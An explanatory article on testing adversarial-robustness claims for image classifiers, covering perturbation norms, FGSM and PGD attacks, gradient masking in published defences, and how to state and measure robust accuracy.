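# Testing claims that a neural network resists small adversarial perturbations

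## What a robustness claim says and how attacks test it

A machine-learning model is adversarially robust if its answers stay correct when someone slightly changes its input to cause an error. A changed input that the model misclassifies is called an adversarial example. The standard case is an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice. The classifier then gives the altered copy a wrong label, often with high confidence. Over the past decade, researchers have published hundreds of models built to withstand such changes, usually with a figure for how well they do so.

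The problem is older than deep learning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces one early form to 2004, when researchers fooled the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a chosen wrong class. The altered photographs looked identical to the originals, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

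### Networks, datasets and the size of a change

Most robustness claims concern convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the image. The usual examples are ResNets, which stack many such layers and add shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers past that block. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The test images mostly come from three public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, typically about 150,000 numbers each after cropping.

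A claim also needs a limit on the change, since an attacker free to replace the whole picture could fool anything. Scale the numbers in an image x to the range 0 to 1 and write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to them. Two measures of its size, or norms, are in common use:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation bound ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every number in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 bound of 0.5 is tighter when the change is spread evenly, allowing only about 2.3 steps per number. But it also lets the attacker change a single number by half the full range, which the ℓ∞ bound forbids. Robustness under one of these bounds therefore does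 not imply robustness under the other.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the 186 adversarially trained models listed under the four usual settings of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks used as the common benchmark.

| Dataset and bound | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
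| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. For a classifier f and N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

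where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum makes this a worst case: a single bad δ anywhere in the allowed region costs the model the whole image. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Random testing provides little evidence about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary searches for it directly. Testing every allowed perturbation is also infeasible. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a small image can take 17 values (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), the image has roughly 10 to the power 3,780 allowed variants.

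### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how an invisible change can have a large effect. Suppose it computes a score w·x + b, with one weight for each input number, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the score. A perturbation shifts the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ bound the attacker gets the largest shift by moving every input the full distance ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the total is

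ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 8/255 can shift the score by up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image that scored +0.5 would then score −0.46 and change class, although each input contributed only about 0.0003 to the shift. If the attacker moved each input up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. This is why a network can tolerate visible noise and still fail on an invisible pattern. An ℓ2 bound of 0.5 on the perturbation would limit the shift to 0.28 on the same classifier.

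Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and pointed out that the shift grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. They tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which rose to 99% at ε = 0.25. That bound would be very large for a photograph, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered ones easily.

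Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly around each image. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what the proposal assumes. The arithmetic above still explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

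### FGSM and PGD

For a deep network the gradient takes over the role of the weights. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same procedure can compute how it would respond to a small change in each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this once:

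x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here L(x, y) is the loss on image x with true label y, and ∇ₓ is its gradient with respect to the image. The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε, whichever the gradient indicates will raise the loss. On a linear two-class model, this is exactly the worst perturbation. On a deep network, it is an estimate based on the gradient at one point, but it is often good enough. At ε = 0.25, it made an undefended MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images.

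Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many short steps and computes the gradient afresh at each. (The name speaks of descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) Under an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows:

1. Start at the original image or at a random point within the allowed region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
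4. Project: set any value that has moved more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model errs or the budget of steps runs out.

In symbols, the update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. If a pixel value starts at 100, the bound is 8 and the step is 2, four steps in one direction bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form, in which the attacker steps in the direction of steepest ascent for the norm that defines the bound. For an ℓ2 bound, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the perturbation back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

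An undefended network offers little resistance. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The median image needed three steps, so its predicted class changed before any pixel value could have reached the limit. With defended networks, some images need thousands of steps before they are misclassified.

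PGD is well regarded largely because of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and it may not apply to a defence that interferes with the gradients.

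### What the attacker knows

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights. A white-box attacker has full access to the weights and code, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, which may be the scores for every class or just the final label. NIST notes that recent black-box methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A transfer attack doesn't need gradients from the target model, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target.

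How much the choice matters is plain from a single CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained and then attacked in several ways at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a second copy trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

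The network is the same in every row. An evaluator who ran only the last attack would report almost perfect robustness for a model that fails on more than half of the test images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend white-box evaluation, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the converse does not hold.

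An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using full knowledge of how the defence works. Running an existing attack with its default settings is not adaptive, even if the attack reads every weight, because its designers tuned it against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues consider results from non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, even though almost all had already faced some adaptive attack in their original papers.

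### Families of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Detection adds a component that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Purification tries to remove any perturbation from the input before classification. Randomisation adds noise or random transformations at prediction time, so that the attacker has no fixed function to work against. Certified methods provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given bound changes the prediction. Some certificates have a stated probability of error.

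Adversarial training is the most widely studied of these. Mądry and colleagues defined it as finding the weights that minimise the loss, where the loss on each image is the largest that an allowed perturbation can produce. PGD approximates this maximum. The weaker FGSM is a poor substitute, and at the larger bounds they tried, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's collection, a large convolutional network, reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, while the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images. Recent work also applies adversarial training to transformers. *S2O* (2026) reports gains of 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points under AutoAttack for two transformers on a small set of ImageNet classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses adversarially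 trained convolutional networks and transformers for ImageNet, tested at ε = 4/255 on a random sample of 1,000 images.

### Certified, true and measured accuracy

All such figures stand in a fixed relation to the quantity they are meant to estimate:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

If a valid certificate covers a correctly classified image, no allowed perturbation can change its predicted label, so the image counts as robust. If an image is robust, every attack on it fails, so it also counts as correct under attack. Certified accuracy is therefore at most robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack, provided that all three figures use the same test images, norm and ε.

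*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 model with 81.1% clean accuracy. At an ℓ2 bound of 36/255, 69.9% of the test images were certified and 76.1% survived AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%, and nobody knows whether adversarial examples exist for the 22% of images in between. The gap can be much smaller. The paper also cites an older model with 35.3% certified accuracy and 35.4% accuracy under attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, but that model classifies only 48.9% of clean images correctly. Comparing the two figures can also reveal mistakes, because accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy.

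Most defences have no certificate, so the only bound on their robust accuracy is the upper bound from attacks. Further attacks can only lower that bound or leave it unchanged. When evaluators run several attacks on the same model, an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the combined accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

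One successful perturbation within the bound disproves the robustness claim for that image, however it was found. A failed attack does not by itself prove that the image is robust, because the attack may have stopped too early, or the defence may have left the model with gradients that don't guide the attack towards a successful perturbation, a condition known as gradient masking.

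## How a defence survives weak attacks without being robust

Tramèr and colleagues give a minimal example of gradient masking, in which an undefended classifier's logits, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, are rounded to a very fine grid. The rounding hardly ever changes which class scores highest, so the classifier makes the same mistakes as before. But a rounded score stays constant under small enough changes to the input, so backpropagation returns a gradient of zero. PGD then has no direction to step in, and every correctly classified image seems to survive the attack. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by deleting the rounding step or by comparing the outputs at nearby points instead of using backpropagation.

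Real defences mask their gradients in less obvious ways. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, as opposed to masking that a network acquires during training. The paper distinguishes shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

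### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step in the model has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the value 0.69 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Adding 8/255 brings it to 0.72 and switches on a seventh digit. But a very small change flips no digit, so the derivative at 0.69 is zero and PGD misses a change well within its bound. Once the digits flip, the network behind the encoding is as easy to mislead as any other. *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 survey, describes the same effect in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers coarsely and have rounding steps whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get round this by computing the attack on a smooth, full-precision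 copy.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that change something at random for each prediction. Stochastic activation pruning sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, and another defence randomly resizes the image and pads it with zeros. PGD computes its gradient for one random draw, but the next prediction uses a different draw, so a step that helped against the first may do nothing against the second. A perturbation can still raise the loss under almost every draw. To find it, the attacker averages the gradient over several draws before each step, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Ten draws per step were enough against the pruning defence. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, and it succeeded on every image, even when they required the classifier to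 err in all ten of ten runs.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in long computations. Two of the defences purify each image with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. PixelDefend searches near the input for a more probable image. Defense-GAN runs many steps of gradient descent to find the generator output closest to the input. To differentiate through this process, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all its stages. If each of 50 stages scales the gradient by 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which a 32-bit floating-point format can only store as zero. If each scales it by 10, the product is too large for the format.

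Neither outcome implies that purification removes the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues searched the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce and found some that were close to a test image and fooled the classifier. A perfect purifier would pass these images on unchanged. These examples needed only 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the same classifier without a defence.

### Nine defences from one conference

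Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, in part. When a defence included a step without a useful derivative, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of that step.

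| Defence | Masking | Test images, norm | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations (JPEG compression, patch replacement and others) | shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | a detector, not proposed as a defence | 5% |
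| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | single-step attack only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 16% | 15% |

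The ℓ∞ bound was 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it was 0.015. The two defences whose figures did not fall are both forms of adversarial training, which leaves gradients that attacks can use.

Masking can also weaken a defence that works. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. Under the new attack, its accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The attack used to generate the training examples was too weak to get past the encoding, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

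Nine papers from one year are a small sample and weak evidence of how common masking is now. Only four of the nine had complete public code at the time, so Athalye and colleagues rebuilt some of the others, and for PixelDefend they used a related generative model in place of the original. But masking still occurs. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that purify images by compressing and reconstructing them. The attack on one defence worked about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, so the gradient had been of little use. The paper attributes that defence's apparent robustness to masking. Designers of new defences now often check for masking themselves, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which follows the guidelines of Athalye and colleagues.

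### k-Winners-Take-All

In most defences, masking is a side effect, but in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to produce it. They tried to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than remove them.

Their defence replaces a network's activation function, the simple operation that follows each layer. The usual choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The k-Winners-Take-All function (k-WTA) looks at all N outputs of a layer together:

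φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

The number k is a fixed fraction γ of N, rounded down. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 10,000 outputs passes on its 1,000 largest.

Suppose a layer has the four outputs (5.00, 3.01, 3.00, 1.00) and k is 2. It passes on (5.00, 3.01, 0, 0). A slight change to the image raises the third output by 0.02, and the layer now passes on (5.00, 0, 3.02, 0). If a neuron in the next layer weights the second output by +1 and the third by −1, its total drops by 6.03. With ReLU it would have dropped by 0.02. The jump then changes which outputs later layers keep.

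As long as the same outputs win in every layer, the network is a linear function of the image. When the winners change, the network switches to a different linear function and its output jumps. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random initial weights, each linear function covers a smaller region of inputs as the layer gets wider. They could still train the network because a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few training images at a time.

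The k-WTA paper reports the lowest accuracy across several attacks on an 18-layer ResNet, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and γ = 0.1. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 0% for the ReLU network and 13.1% for the k-WTA version. With adversarial training, the figures were 43.6% for ReLU and 50.7% for k-WTA, though Tramèr and colleagues cite the k-WTA figure as 50.0%.

Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons why the work on obfuscated gradients should not apply to their defence. First, BPDA would need a smooth stand-in for k-WTA in every layer, and the errors would accumulate. Second, transfer attacks, which need no gradient from the defended network, did less damage than the white-box attacks, and the plain k-WTA network kept 62.6% accuracy against them. If masking were the network's only protection, one would expect transfer attacks to do more damage. But this inference holds only if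 the transfer attack is strong. Tramèr and colleagues point out that two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Such an attack can't refute a claim of 13% or 50% robust accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then moved away from a test image in a random direction and plotted the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. As the image changed by up to 0.1%, the lead repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to a new level. PGD's gradient is correct for the plateau on which it was computed, but a normal step crosses many plateaus.

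Their final attack therefore estimated the slope over a wider area. At each step it drew random noise patterns δ, with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value, and used every pattern with both signs, for 20,000 perturbed copies of the image in total. The direction of the step was

g(x) ∝ Σ [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)]

where L is the cross-entropy loss and the sum runs over the noise patterns. Although this formula adds up gradients, Tramèr and colleagues describe the method as a black-box one based on finite differences, that is, on how much the loss differs between nearby points. The distinction matters, because differences in the loss include the jumps between plateaus and the gradient on a single plateau does not. On a staircase the ground is level almost everywhere, yet anyone who compares the height a few steps ahead with the height a few steps behind can tell which way is up.

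After 100 such steps, the plain network had 0% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 0.16%. The attack takes a lot of computation, with about two million perturbed copies per image, but the threat model set no limit on this. The defence had also made adversarial training useless, because PGD could not find the adversarial examples of a k-WTA network during training either, and the network had learned from poor ones.

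### Logits too large for the arithmetic

A network can also mask its gradients without any unusual component, simply because its logits are far apart. The softmax function turns logits z into probabilities,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the cross-entropy loss is −log p for the true class. The derivative of this loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Backpropagation starts from these derivatives and multiplies everything else by them. If they are all zero, so is the whole gradient.

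With two classes, only the lead of the true class's logit over the other one matters:

| Lead | Probability of the wrong class | Stored as a 32-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 |

In the last row, the probability of the true class rounds to exactly 1, so the two derivatives are 1 − 1 = 0 and 0. Dividing both logits by 100 reduces the lead to 1.1 and raises the wrong class's probability to 0.25. The predicted class doesn't change, but the gradient is no longer zero.

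Defensive distillation owed its early success to this effect. The method trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities, again at temperature T. This second network is used at temperature 1, which makes its predictions more confident, according to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). After training at T = 100, an attack that changes a few pixels to obtain a chosen wrong class succeeded on only 0.45% of MNIST digits.

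Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why. During training, the network compensates for the division by making its logits about T times larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax saturates and the gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% against an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection.

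*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a longer paper by the same two researchers, reports that attacks working directly on the logits succeeded on every image, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average ℓ2 distortion for an MNIST digit only from 1.76 to 2.2. Dividing the logits by T should have made FGSM work again too, but distilled networks still resisted it, for reasons that remained unexplained.

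Saturation can occur in a network that has no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. When the researchers ran PGD on a 20-layer ResNet trained on clearly filled and clearly blank bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 bubbles they tried.

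In one such case, traced by hand, a filled-in mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision. The format can represent smaller values less precisely, but some systems replace them with zero, which makes the gradient zero too. A similar-looking mark with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 did not have this problem.

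Mahmood and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, which contains no exponential and can't saturate in this way. On a ResNet trained on both clear bubbles and ambiguous marks, attacks using cross-entropy left 16.8% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the entire image. Attacks using the logit difference left 0% at both bounds. However, a ResNet trained only on clear bubbles kept 99.5% accuracy at 16/255 even against the new loss, and fell to 0% only at the largest bound. A zero gradient therefore shows that the attack failed to test the network, which may still be robust at that bound.

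The choice of loss matters much more for some defences than for others. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, ran 100 steps of PGD on a range of published models. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.1% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy and 40.1% when it used the logit difference, close to its 39.8% under AutoAttack. For the other CIFAR-10 models at the same ℓ∞ bound, the two losses gave accuracies within three percentage points of each other, and cross-entropy was sometimes the stronger attack. Yu and colleagues attribute the gaps to rounding and underflow. But changing the loss also changes which wrong classes the attack favours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of these numerical errors.

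### The wrong loss and too few steps

Attacks also fail on models whose gradients are good. One reason is that the perturbation with the highest loss may not cause a misclassification. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one, and one allowed perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, while another gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0. Cross-entropy is higher for the first perturbation (1.08 against 0.80), but only the second makes the model err. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore ends at an image that the model classifies correctly, however good its search. Maximising the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit avoids this problem, because that difference is positive exactly when the model errs.

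The mismatch is often worse when a defence includes a detector. Tramèr and colleagues examined one that adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD maximises the model's confidence in the wrong class, and the detector reacts to that abnormal confidence, so more steps only make the image easier to catch. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for perturbations that reproduced the logits of an ordinary image from another class. The model misclassified every image, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. When they also accounted for the noise in the attack, the detector caught none.

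The other reason is that the attack stops too early. Tramèr and colleagues found a clear case in an ensemble, a group of networks that average their predictions, whose training rewarded disagreement about the wrong classes. Nothing in the design suggested masking. The original evaluation had used ten PGD steps of ε/10 each. Ten such steps are just enough to carry a pixel value from its original to the limit if all of them go the same way, and any change of direction leaves it short. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, accuracy fell as follows:

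| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, as published | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second type of attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| Several repeats of the second attack | 0% |

PGD made no further progress after 250 steps. The second attack starts instead with a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

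## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

"This network is robust to adversarial examples" is too vague to test. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, such a claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A testable version is: "Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the network classifies at least 60% correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255, even if the attacker knows its weights and code and counts any wrong class as a success." Changing the images, the type or size of perturbation, or the attacker's knowledge or goal can change the percentage.

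An attacker who needs one particular wrong class has fewer perturbations to choose from than one who accepts any wrong class, so accuracy should be higher under a targeted attack. In malware detection, the defender may care only about malicious programs being classified as harmless.

The defender can keep some secrets even when the attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They allow random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction, but not a fixed random vector added to the network's output, because the attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

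An attack can refute the claim only if its perturbations stay within the stated bound, though a larger perturbation may still show that the defence is of little use. In 2024 researchers reported that they had reduced the accuracy of a new defence, the multi-resolution self-ensemble, to nearly zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced the result to a bug. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round applied the 8/255 limit to the change from the previous round's output instead of the change from the original image. After two rounds the perturbation had reached 15.8/255, and after twenty it could reach 160/255. Two of the attackers confirmed the mistake. With the bound enforced, Fort, who had helped design the defence, measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100, although on a stronger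 version of the defence than the one originally attacked.

Papers also differ in which images they count. Robust accuracy covers all test images, but many papers report an attack success rate, which covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports this rate and notes that the counted images may then differ between models. Suppose model A classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, while model B classifies 70% correctly and the attack succeeds on 30% of those. B has the lower attack success rate, but its robust accuracy is also lower, at 49% against A's 54%.

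### Defences that reject inputs or answer randomly

A classifier that rejected every input would never give a wrong answer, so a claim about a defence that can reject inputs needs two further rules. The first determines whether a rejected adversarial example counts as a success for the attacker. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) does not count it as one, which makes sense if the harm comes from wrong answers, but not if the attacker wants to stop the system from working. The second determines how much rejecting clean images counts against the defence. A detector usually has a threshold, and a stricter one catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting this trade-off over all thresholds, as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, instead of reporting one convenient point. The claim should also state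 whether the system may reject an image that is merely noisy.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the definition of robust accuracy changes for a randomised classifier, because the same input can get different labels in different runs. If a perturbation fools the model in 30% of runs, an attacker with ten tries has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if the defender takes a majority vote over many runs, the same perturbation almost always fails. The claim must therefore state how many runs produce an answer, how many tries the attacker gets, and how often the model must err for an attack to count as successful.

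### Where the usual bounds come from

A norm bound is a proxy for a human judgement that the picture still shows the same thing. Croce and colleagues took their values from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should not change. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The MNIST bound can be much larger because the digits are nearly pure black and white. For ImageNet, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) used at most 16/255, on the grounds that people see such changes as slight noise, if at all. RobustBench later adopted 4/255. Researchers were still using 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet in November 2026.

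These values are conventions, not the thresholds at which people begin to notice a change. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers could tell that most perturbed images had been altered from 4/255 upwards, and over 80% of them at 8/255. However, people can notice the noise and still identify the object correctly.

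A smaller ε gives the attacker fewer options, so it can only raise a model's robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model of Lai and colleagues, for example, was 13.5 points more accurate under attack at an ℓ2 bound of 36/255 than at 108/255. A reader who sees only the higher figure may overestimate the model. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 as a typical bound for MNIST and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet, each about a third of the value given above. At the other extreme, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture solid grey, so accuracy above random guessing at that bound means the attack is faulty.

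Comparing claims under different norms requires a conversion. For an image with n numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The right-hand side is reached when every number changes by the full amount. On CIFAR-10, √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74.

| Dataset | Numbers per image | ℓ∞ bound | Greatest ℓ2 length within it | Usual ℓ2 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
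| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 3.0 |

A model that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation of up to 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image also withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Conversely, robustness at ℓ∞ 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 length of 0.031, because the attacker could put the whole change into one of the image's 3,072 numbers. The MNIST value of 8.4 is large given that, according to Carlini and colleagues, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of another digit is less than 9.

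### One bound or a whole curve

Accuracy at a single ε also doesn't show how quickly a model gets worse as ε grows. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools model A is 9/255 on every image, while the smallest that fools model B is 3/255 on half of the images and 20/255 on the rest. At 8/255, A has 100% robust accuracy and B has 50%. At 10/255, A has 0% and B still has 50%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy against ε until accuracy reaches zero. The height of the curve at ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on image x.

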